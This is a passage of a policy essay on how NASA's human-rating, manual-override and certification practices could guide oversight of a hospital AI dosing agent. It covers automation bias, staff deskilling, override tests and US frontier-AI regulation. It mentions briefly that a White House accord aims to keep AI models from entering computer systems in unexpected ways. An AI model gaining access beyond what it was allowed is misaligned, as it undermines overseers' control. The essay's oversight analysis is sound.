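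Under manual control, Wilmore held the capsule steady while engineers worked on the problem. His crewmate, Suni Williams, said the automatic system would have aborted the approach if the capsule had drifted too far, and investigators later judged that backing away could have been more dangerous. But manual control alone could not have completed the docking. The Space Review quotes the investigators' finding that Starliner could not dock until some thrusters were working again, so the people on the ground who restarted them were as important as the pilot.

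Wilmore's training also mattered. He had spent Saturdays in the simulator with a rendezvous specialist, although they had never practiced losing four thrusters that pushed in the same direction.

### The arguments for automation and for manual control

Computers react faster than people, do not tire, and can repeat a maneuver thousands of times in simulation before anyone's life depends on it. A crew may be unconscious or absent, so NASA does not allow life-sustaining functions to depend on the crew's actions. Every manual mode needs its own software, displays and training, and lets a pilot interfere with a computer that is right. The Mir collision happened under manual control, while Dragon's automatic dockings have worked. On Starship, the lander's sensors may also measure the ground better than a pilot can see it from the high cabin.

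A pilot can respond to problems that engineers did not imagine and so could not test the automation against. A pilot also provides dissimilar redundancy, because a software error does not affect human judgment in the same way. The Inspector General pointed out that astronauts used backup manual control on all six Apollo landings, according to The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*. Manual control could also matter near the lunar south pole, where there are steep slopes and rocks up to 65 feet across.

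The Apollo record is less decisive than it sounds. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell explains that the computer still fired the thrusters and adjusted the engine while the commander chose where to go. Apollo's computer could not detect boulders, but a modern lander can carry sensors that do. The same division of labor would still suit Starship, because a pilot could move the landing point without balancing the vehicle by hand.

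The case for manual control is stronger for a first landing than for a routine docking. A long record of successful automatic operation in ordinary conditions reduces the need for a pilot, but Starship has no such record. Manual controls will help only if the crew can practice with them, and GAO warned in 2025 that Starship's delays might leave astronauts too little time to train.

### What the EU requires

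Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

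Article 14 of the EU AI Act is largely similar to NASA's rules on monitoring and override, but it has no equivalent of the Cooper-Harper rating. It requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no time limit for catching them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though experiments suggest that awareness is not enough to prevent it.

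### Do people catch AI errors?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their average includes the three cases with unaltered advice, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the other three.

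In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the effect in a later experiment. Solving puzzles is very different from hospital work, but the results show that people can accept an answer they were capable of rejecting.

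Experienced people catch more of an AI's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers gave the right rating about 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 percent. In the earlier accident sequence for the dosing agent, the nurse missed half of the dangerous doses. If she missed 80 percent, that sequence would kill or disable 1.6 patients a year instead of one.

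People may miss a larger share of dangerous errors on real wards than in these experiments, because such errors would be much rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered baggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A nurse who has seen the agent give a thousand sensible doses has good reason to expect another, which makes a dangerous one easy to miss.

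Asking a person to approve every order would not solve the problem either. Reviewing two million dosing orders a year at one minute each would take about 91 hours a day, or more than 11 eight-hour shifts. A hospital that assigned fewer people would be asking them to approve orders without reading them.

### When the AI is better than its supervisor

"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in Science that month. The system and generalist physicians with reference materials each worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The cases were simulated, so nobody treated a patient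 based on the answers, and physicians had no chance to notice at the bedside what was missing from the file.

A physician who replaced the system's answer every time they disagreed would bring its accuracy down to their own. To help, a supervisor has to recognize particular errors. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the supervisor changes to wrong ones. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

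*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

The system errs on 17 percent of hard cases, so a physician who corrected half of those errors would do more harm than good by changing more than about 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. This limit falls as the AI improves. If the dosing agent were right 99.9 percent of the time, a pharmacist who corrected 80 percent of its errors would do more harm than good by wrongly changing more than about 1 in 1,250 correct doses.

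*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This is a strong argument against having staff second-guess every dose, but not against letting them intervene. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a needless pause is usually much less harmful than a tenfold overdose. The nurse may also see that a patient is sweating and confused before any blood test reaches the agent. She should therefore be able to move a patient to the safe state for that drug without anyone's permission. She should need a pharmacist or physician to agree before setting a different dose and keeping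 it running, unless waiting would be dangerous.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Supervisors can also lose the skill they need to override an AI system. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

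New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent.

The hospitals could adapt Wilmore's Saturdays in the simulator by having each nurse and pharmacist set doses without the agent for one shift a month, with the gate still checking those doses. They would lose some of the agent's benefit on those shifts. But the agent's safe states depend on staff who can take over, so the hospitals should treat this practice as part of using the agent.

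### A test of override for the dosing agent

The abort drills measure how staff respond to a fault, usually after an alarm, but an override test should measure whether staff notice a mistake when no alarm sounds. The test should use doses that are within the gate's limits but wrong for the patient, because only a person is likely to catch these errors.

The hospital could test its pharmacists the way airports test baggage screeners. Some X-ray scanners insert an image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then show the screener afterward that it was a test. During the certificate's first stage, pharmacists have to approve every dose, which means about 20,000 orders for 1,000 patients at 20 decisions each. The hospital could add 200 false orders to the queue, or about 1 in 100. The gate must be unable to release them, and the software should reveal each one as soon as the pharmacist has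 decided. The hospital should spread the test across many pharmacists and include nights and weekends.

Nurses need a separate test, because they have to notice trouble after a dose has started. Testers could connect a mannequin to a real pump that empties into a bag, and include the mannequin among a nurse's normal patients on the ward. Clinicians would have to settle the limits below.

| Measure | How to count it | Limit |
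|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the wrong order until someone questions it | Half the time the error would take to cause serious harm |
| Time to act | From that question until a safe dose or safe state is in place | A quarter of the same time |
| Share of errors corrected | Planted errors that staff fix within both time limits | At least 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Correct orders made dangerous | Real orders that staff change in a way that could cause serious harm | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

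A nurse would have 15 minutes to notice an insulin overdose that becomes dangerous after 30 minutes, and another 7.5 minutes to act. To meet the 90 percent limit, pharmacists could miss no more than 12 of the 200 false orders. After each mannequin test, the nurse should also answer the three Cooper-Harper questions about the controls. A rating worse than 3 would require a redesign even if she had acted in time, because a busier nurse might act too late.

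The hospital should repeat the test every six months and after any change to the screens or the model. It should keep testing even if the agent has a good safety record, because staff will see fewer real errors as the agent improves and may become less alert. If staff fail the test, the hospital should replace the assumed rate at which they catch errors in its risk assessment with the measured rate. An agent should not move to the next stage if it meets its safety threshold only on the assumption that nurses will catch its mistakes.

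## How authority is divided between vendor and agency

A risk limit or an override test protects people only if someone with no strong reason to pass a failing system has the power to refuse it. NASA divides this power among the company that builds a spacecraft, the program that buys it, and officials whose budgets depend on neither. For AI systems, the same power would have to come from organizations that do not yet work together.

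### A certification decision, step by step

NASA assigns its human-rating directive, NPR 8705.2C, to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance and not to the part of the agency that runs the flights. The decision takes years, because the program manager builds up a certification package over a series of design reviews. Officials can therefore object while a change is still fairly cheap. For a spacecraft that a company builds, the steps are roughly these:

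1. The vendor submits its design data, its analysis of each serious hazard, and the results of ground and flight tests. It also has to disclose where the design falls short of a requirement.
2. NASA's program manager defines the reference missions, sets out how the crew would survive emergencies on them, and decides whether the vendor's evidence is good enough. The manager then requests the certificate and accepts the remaining risk for the program.
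3. Three Technical Authorities have to agree. The engineering authority checks that the design works and meets its standards, the safety authority checks the hazard analysis and the risk estimate, and the health authority checks that the vehicle can keep its crew alive and well.
4. The director of Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts train, accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.
5. The Administrator signs the certificate.

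Steps 2 to 4 reflect NASA's general rule for any serious remaining risk, which requires three separate agreements, none of which can substitute for another. A Technical Authority must agree that the analysis is sound, the people who will bear the risk (or someone who speaks for them) must agree to take it, and the manager must accept it.

NASA also expects the Technical Authorities to agree with the program, long before the final review, on which failures the design must survive. A program manager cannot waive a human-rating requirement alone, because NASA leaves that decision to whoever is responsible for the requirement. But the Technical Authorities can approve a standard way of controlling hazards for which a backup makes little sense, such as radiation or orbital debris, so the program doesn't have to request a waiver for every way debris could strike the vehicle.

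The certificate normally covers the whole crewed system, but the program manager may seek separate certification for one element that NASA is buying separately. Each commercial crew mission still needs its own readiness decision, which covers both launch and return under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022).

The procedure is weaker for the Moon landers because the Associate Administrator who signs for them also proposes their safety threshold and is responsible for the missions. The Technical Authorities still have to agree, but the final signature no longer comes from outside the organization that wants the landing to go ahead.

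### How an engineer can object

NASA expects anyone who disagrees with a decision to either support it or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. They take this document to the next level of management, and the appeal can go as high as the Administrator. The person who objected receives the decision and the reasons for it.

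The joint statement prevents a manager from weakening an engineer's objection when summarizing it. But the procedure still lets a program manager go ahead while a disagreement with a Technical Authority is unresolved, as long as senior officials on both sides know. That is reasonable for a design drawing, which engineers can revise, but the appeal would be pointless if the disputed step were a launch.

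### Why separate funding matters

NASA created the Technical Authorities because of the Columbia accident. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their resources. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control requirements and waivers, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

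A program that pays its own reviewers can weaken them without overruling them. Suppose a safety engineer wants three months to test a suspect valve. If the program manager controls the budget, she can decline to pay for the test, and the final review will contain no evidence against the valve. An engineer with separate funding can run the test before arguing about the schedule.

The best evidence on whether vendors should choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck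 some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so separate payment may not have produced the whole effect.

NASA's arrangement is only partly independent by this standard. The Technical Authorities are funded separately from the program, but they answer to the same Administrator, and staff know when the Administrator wants to launch. Outside bodies such as GAO and the Inspector General can criticize a decision but cannot block it.

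### Insight, oversight and the commercial model

NASA supervises contractors in two ways, which it calls insight and oversight. Insight is the right to see the contractor's work and data, which can range from reading quarterly reports to inspecting a factory. Oversight is the power to direct, approve or refuse the work. If NASA uses this power to reject a decision, the contractor cannot proceed until the two sides resolve the disagreement.

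NASA owned the shuttle's design and could direct changes to it. Under the commercial model, the company designs, owns and operates the vehicle, and NASA buys flights for a fixed price. NASA states what the vehicle has to achieve and lets the company decide how. The company can propose its own engineering standard in place of one of NASA's, but it has to convince NASA that the substitute meets the same safety objective.

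NASA has broad insight during development but less oversight than it had over the shuttle. If a part meets the contract, NASA generally has to change the contract, and usually pay for the change, before it can order the company to redesign the part. It keeps oversight when it approves hazard controls and alternative standards, makes milestone payments, and grants or withholds certification.

This division of authority lets companies find cheaper and sometimes better designs. It also delays disagreements until late in the project, when NASA's main remaining power is to refuse the whole vehicle. This is partly why the dispute over manual control of SpaceX's lunar lander is hard to settle. NASA can see what SpaceX is building, but the two can still disagree about what the requirement means.

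A refusal is also credible only if NASA can manage without the vehicle. NASA paid for seats on Russian Soyuz capsules while it waited for Boeing and SpaceX, and it hired two companies to avoid depending on one. A hospital has a similar alternative as long as its staff can still set doses themselves. If they lose that skill, the hospital will find it much harder to refuse an update, even if its contract gives it the right to.

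### Private passengers

When people buy their own trip to space, however, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not certify that the vehicle is safe for them. It licenses commercial launches mainly to protect the public. For example, the expected number of casualties among people not involved in the launch may not exceed 0.0001.

Those people must give informed consent instead. Under the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, which took effect in February 2007, the operator must tell each passenger in writing about the known hazards and the safety record of similar vehicles. It must also disclose that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passenger must have a chance to ask questions, then signs a consent form and waives claims against the government.

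A 2004 law bars the FAA from regulating a vehicle's design to protect its occupants, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Congress intended this as a temporary learning period that would end in 2012, but has extended it several times. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 moved the end date to January 1, 2028.

Crew Dragon has flown under both systems. It carries NASA's astronauts under a NASA certificate, but it took four private passengers into orbit in September 2021 on the basis of their consent.

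The argument for a learning period is that rules written without much experience may lock in the wrong design. That is a fair concern for an industry with few flights, but much less so for a dosing agent, which would treat as many people in a day as most spacecraft have ever carried. Consent also protects a space tourist mainly because the tourist can stay home, which a hospital patient usually cannot do.

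### Who could fill NASA's roles for AI

NASA is both the customer and the certifier, and it can refuse to fly. Its engineers have designed spacecraft themselves, so they know what to ask a vendor, and the vendor needs the sale. The main difference with AI is that the developer usually knows far more than the buyer and has many other customers.

| NASA's role | Who could fill it for AI | Main weakness |
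|---|---|---|
| Customer who can refuse | A hospital or other purchaser | Few AI specialists and little influence over a large developer |
| Technical expert | A government institute that tests models | Little knowledge of hospital wards |
| Certifier | A sector regulator, such as the FDA | Limited access to the developer's models and training records |
| Independent reviewer | A private auditor | The developer often chooses and pays it |
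| Someone who speaks for the people at risk | A panel of patients | No formal power at present |

None of these bodies could do the whole job. The FDA knows what a dangerous insulin dose is but has less experience with general-purpose models, while a government institute knows more about the models and less about medicine. The main candidate for the expert's role in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. As of mid-2026, it existed only because a Commerce Secretary had created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could therefore abolish it, so it is poorly suited to backing certificates that hospitals would rely on for years.

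NASA can certify one element separately, and the work of certifying a hospital's AI system could be divided in a similar way. An institute could assess the model once for every hospital that uses it, and the regulator could likewise assess the pumps and the gate that checks the agent's orders. Each hospital would still need a certificate for the combination of model, pumps and gate on its own wards.

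### US arrangements in December 2026

Federal policy on advanced AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, rather than on particular uses such as dosing. It began with an executive order of June 2, 2026, which called for a voluntary framework for government review of these models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government had kept the details from the public and shared them only with companies that might take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. In September, the advocacy group ARI and others asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026).

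The government soon showed that it could act without the companies' consent. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

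Export controls are a poor substitute for a certificate because they are meant to limit what foreigners can obtain, and because a developer cannot prepare for a test it does not know. NASA publishes its human-rating requirements, so a company can design to them and an auditor can check whether NASA followed them.

In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as inviting the companies to police themselves. On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January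 31, 2027, they agreed to have minimum internal standards and to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

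Congress has three stronger proposals before it, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and what happens by default:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. A July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to FAI, a think tank.
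- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards.

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that lawmakers should model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. He meant the FAA's regulation of aircraft, not its consent rules for spaceflight. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the pace of progress. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would do the testing. The government could block internal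 training as well as commercial releases, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Amodei, quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who decides on release | Who can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The government, if the company takes part | The company | No one else under the framework, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
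| White House accord | The company's safety team, its auditor and its board | The company | The company |
| FRONTIER | Independent verifiers and the regulator | The company, unless the government intervenes | The government |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers and the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | The company, if it meets government standards | The Commerce Secretary |
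| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators, and government or licensed testers | The company, unless the government intervenes | The government, including during training |

In NASA's terms, an auditor under the accord has insight but no oversight. The same is true of the outside evaluators Anthropic gave permanent access in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They may find a serious problem, but the company still decides what to do about it.

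Of the six, MONITOR is closest to human-rating in how it handles inconclusive evidence. A regulator that has to approve a model can wait for better evidence, but one that can only block dangerous models has to let a model go ahead unless someone can show it is dangerous. This difference mattered the night before the Challenger launch in 1986, when engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against launching in the cold. One of them later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They could not prove that the boosters would fail, and their managers withdrew the objection.

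MONITOR, the model regulator, would determine whether a model was fit for general release, but the FDA or another health regulator would still have to decide whether a dosing agent was fit to set insulin doses. MONITOR could help by sharing its test results and records of the model's training, which a hospital could not obtain on its own.

### Capture, delay and scarce expertise

Critics of licensing worry that the industry will end up controlling its regulator. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Large AI developers can afford evaluators and lawyers that small companies cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture.

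Capture can also happen when a regulator relies too heavily on the company's staff. Before two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House committee later found that some of them failed to pass on important safety information. Evaluators who work inside an AI company for years could come to share its view of what is normal, even if someone else pays them.

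Industry can gain too much influence over a regulator, but leaving the decision to the company would give industry even more control. A better remedy is to publish the requirements and have different people set the limits, run the tests and sign the certificate. The regulator could also rotate evaluators about every two years. To help small developers, it could base fees on revenue and assess a widely used model once, letting every company that builds on the model use the results.

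Delaying a new system harms people if it is better than the old one. Suppose a good dosing agent would kill or disable one patient a year, compared with ten for the staff. A three-month review would then lead to about 2.25 more deaths or disabilities. But suppose a bad agent would kill or disable 100 patients a year, and the hospital would need three months to notice. Using it without a review would lead to about 22.5 more deaths or disabilities than leaving the staff in charge. If the review always caught bad agents, it would prevent more harm than it caused as long as more than 1 agent in 11 was bad.

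That result does not justify a slow review. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA sets target dates for its decisions. The companies owe the fees whatever the FDA decides, and they do not choose their reviewers. An AI regulator could work the same way. Legislation can also involve delay. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

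Expertise is the hardest of the three problems, because people who can evaluate an advanced model can usually earn more by building one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one proposal for a frontier AI law and concluded that a rule requiring assessment before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. The proposal assumed private assessors would do the work, but the institute suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

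That is a good argument for assessing models centrally, but thousands of products may eventually be built on them. The regulator would need less expertise if it required safeguards that ordinary engineers can check, such as the gate.

Developers also object that outside reviewers could expose their trade secrets, as an industry group told the Washington Examiner about an earlier draft of the FRONTIER bill. NASA's experience suggests this risk is manageable. Boeing and SpaceX compete directly, and both have shown NASA their designs under rules that protect confidential information.

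### A division of authority for the dosing agent

For the hospital dosing agent, the closest equivalent to NASA's program manager is the hospital executive in charge of introducing it. The executive would assemble the safety case from the developer's evidence and the hospital's tests. Because the executive wants the project to succeed, an official at the health regulator should have the power to certify the agent.

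Three independent authorities would review the case. An engineering authority would check the model, the gate and the pumps. A safety authority would check the risk estimate and run the case reviews of deaths and disabilities. A clinical authority, made up of a senior pharmacist and a physician, would check the doses and the safe states. The regulator would appoint them and pay them from a levy on all hospitals, whether or not they used an agent. Ten full-time reviewers, at an assumed $250,000 each per year, would add $25 to the cost of each of the 100,000 stays a year, or less if several hospital groups shared the reviewers.

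Patients also need someone to accept or refuse the risk on their behalf, as the director of Johnson Space Center does for astronauts. The director oversees the astronauts' training and understands the vehicle, but also runs a center whose work depends on human spaceflight. A panel of former patients and relatives, with its own medical adviser, would have no such stake in the agent. The panel should have a veto, because a purely advisory one would be easy to ignore if the project were late.

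| Decision | Who proposes it | Who has to agree | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the safety threshold and goal | The regulator's analysts | The patient panel | The regulator |
| Grant the certificate or move to the next stage | The hospital executive | All three authorities and the patient panel | The certifying official |
| Waive a requirement | The hospital executive | All three authorities and the patient panel | The certifying official, who publishes the reasons |
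| Approve a delta certification | The developer and the hospital executive | The authorities whose area it affects | The certifying official |
| Stop the agent for one patient | Any nurse or pharmacist | Nobody | The person who proposes it |
| Stop the agent on every ward | The hospital executive or any of the three authorities | Nobody | The person who proposes it |
| Restart it after a hospital-wide stop | The hospital executive | All three authorities | The certifying official |

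The developer would keep control of the design. If the certificate required the dosing table to take over within two minutes of a failure, the developer could choose how to achieve this, or use a different safeguard if it convinced the engineering authority that patients would be at least as safe. In return, the hospital's contract would have to provide insight through complete logs, advance notice of every change, and reports, within a day, of serious errors at other hospitals. To protect its trade secrets, the developer could show its training records only to the regulator's experts.

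The certificate should not protect the developer from lawsuits. The official who signs it accepts the remaining risk on the public's behalf, but that does not excuse a developer that concealed a known flaw or failed to take reasonable care. Amodei likewise argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a frontier model company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability alone would not create the right incentives.

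Any nurse, pharmacist or engineer could lodge a formal dissent, and the certifying official would have to answer it in writing within two weeks. The hospital should adopt a stricter rule than NASA's for dissents awaiting an answer. The agent could continue at its current stage unless someone with the power to stop it did so, but it could not move to a new stage until the official had answered.

Suppose the developer announces that it will withdraw the certified model in 60 days and offers a newer version that scores better on every test. The executive wants to switch at once because waiting would mean weeks of setting doses by hand, but the engineering authority has completed only half of the abort runs. The executive cannot approve the switch, and the developer cannot force it by letting the deadline pass. If testing is not finished in time, the certificate lapses when the old model is withdrawn,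 and the staff set the doses until the official signs a new certificate.

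## What Starliner and Crew Dragon show about divided authority

NASA has divided authority with SpaceX and with Boeing in much the same way, under one program and one type of contract. SpaceX's Crew Dragon received its human-rating certificate in 2020. Boeing's Starliner still has none, and in February 2026 NASA placed the capsule's only crewed flight in the same mishap class as the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

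### A fault NASA already knew about

Starliner steers with small thrusters grouped in four compartments on the outside of its service module, the section behind the crew's capsule. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 showed that these thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, said the investigations into those flights often stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly.

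NASA accepted the risk from Starliner's thrusters for the crewed test flight. Investigators later wrote that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and therefore misjudged how serious they were. Commercial crew vehicles make a crewed test flight before certification, so Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew before the evidence was complete.

They launched on June 5, 2024. The next day, five thrusters shut off near the space station, and the capsule could not move forward and dock until controllers had recovered four of them. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the guidance system stopped using the thrusters, which had not broken, because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside the limits set in the software. Engineers traced the abnormal pressure to heat, which partly vaporized the oxidizer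 before it reached the chamber and made badly secured valve seals bulge into the flow.

### The dispute over the crew's return

NASA had planned a flight of eight to 14 days. The crew stayed at the station while engineers tested thrusters in orbit and on the ground in New Mexico. In mid-August NASA described a two-step decision. The program's control board would meet first, and agency leaders would then settle the plan at a readiness review, so formally the program would not make the final decision.

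The meetings leading up to the decision on the crew's return had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case the decision was made there. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate the data. Interviewees described yelling, and one compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Staff from outside Boeing and the program felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American.

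Some also felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Engineers had described the same reversal the night before the Challenger launch.

NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and it landed safely in September. On the way down, a thruster failed in the crew module, which was not the part of the spacecraft that had caused trouble near the station. That left only one thruster to control movement in one direction, and investigators concluded that losing it too would have killed anyone aboard. The safe landing therefore does not show that the engineers who opposed a crewed return were too cautious. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

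### What investigators and auditors found

NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025, eight months after the docking. The team finished in November, and NASA released the team's 312-page report on February 19, 2026, with many technical details blacked out. To study decision-making, the team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Hindsight can distort interviews held months after a bitter argument, but several people brought up the unprofessional behavior unprompted.

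The team identified three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it with confidence.
- Boeing's systems engineering was weak during the design phase, and it did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough, so the thrusters operated outside the range they were qualified for.
- The culture of NASA's commercial crew program favored having two successful providers, which led it to accept more risk.

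Isaacman called decision making and leadership, rather than any broken part, the most troubling failure, and said that NASA bore a considerable share of the responsibility. After the first uncrewed flight, NASA had planned to assess the workplace culture at Boeing. The investigators found that the culture of NASA's own program needed the same attention.

NASA also declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class. That class includes fatal accidents, but also any event that causes more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, so the label does not measure how close the crew came to dying.

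*NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by NASA's Inspector General, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules. It did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analyzed the failures that occurred in simulation. It then took 21 months to classify the mishap, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous. The auditors also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing and warned that staff shortages could further weaken NASA's oversight.

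The two inquiries point to different remedies. If the contract gave NASA too little access, a better one would help, but it would not have helped with the simulator data, which NASA could already have requested.

### Where Starliner stands

Boeing responded that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" in line with the findings. NASA replaced some of the program's leaders soon after the report came out, according to the Miami Herald. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel told a public meeting that the teams had closed 22 of the flight's 28 anomalies by mid-2026, Spaceflight Now reported.

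Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and it has changed the software so that the thrusters pulse less often. In ground tests these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F. The company is also redesigning the valve part whose seals bulged.

Starliner's next flight, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo. A crew is due to follow in mid-2028, after certification, but *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (Wall, 2026) quotes a statement that NASA is uncertain when certification will come. Isaacman has said that no crew will fly until engineers understand and correct the causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. NASA would thus again require proof that the vehicle is safe before a crew flies. However, it plans to retire the station so soon afterward that Starliner may carry only a few crews there.

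### Crew Dragon under the same program

In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Both agreed to provide human-rated vehicles by 2017, and both were late. The Inspector General noted that SpaceX had "a variety of its own technical challenges", as quoted in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. NASA still certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and the vehicle had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026.

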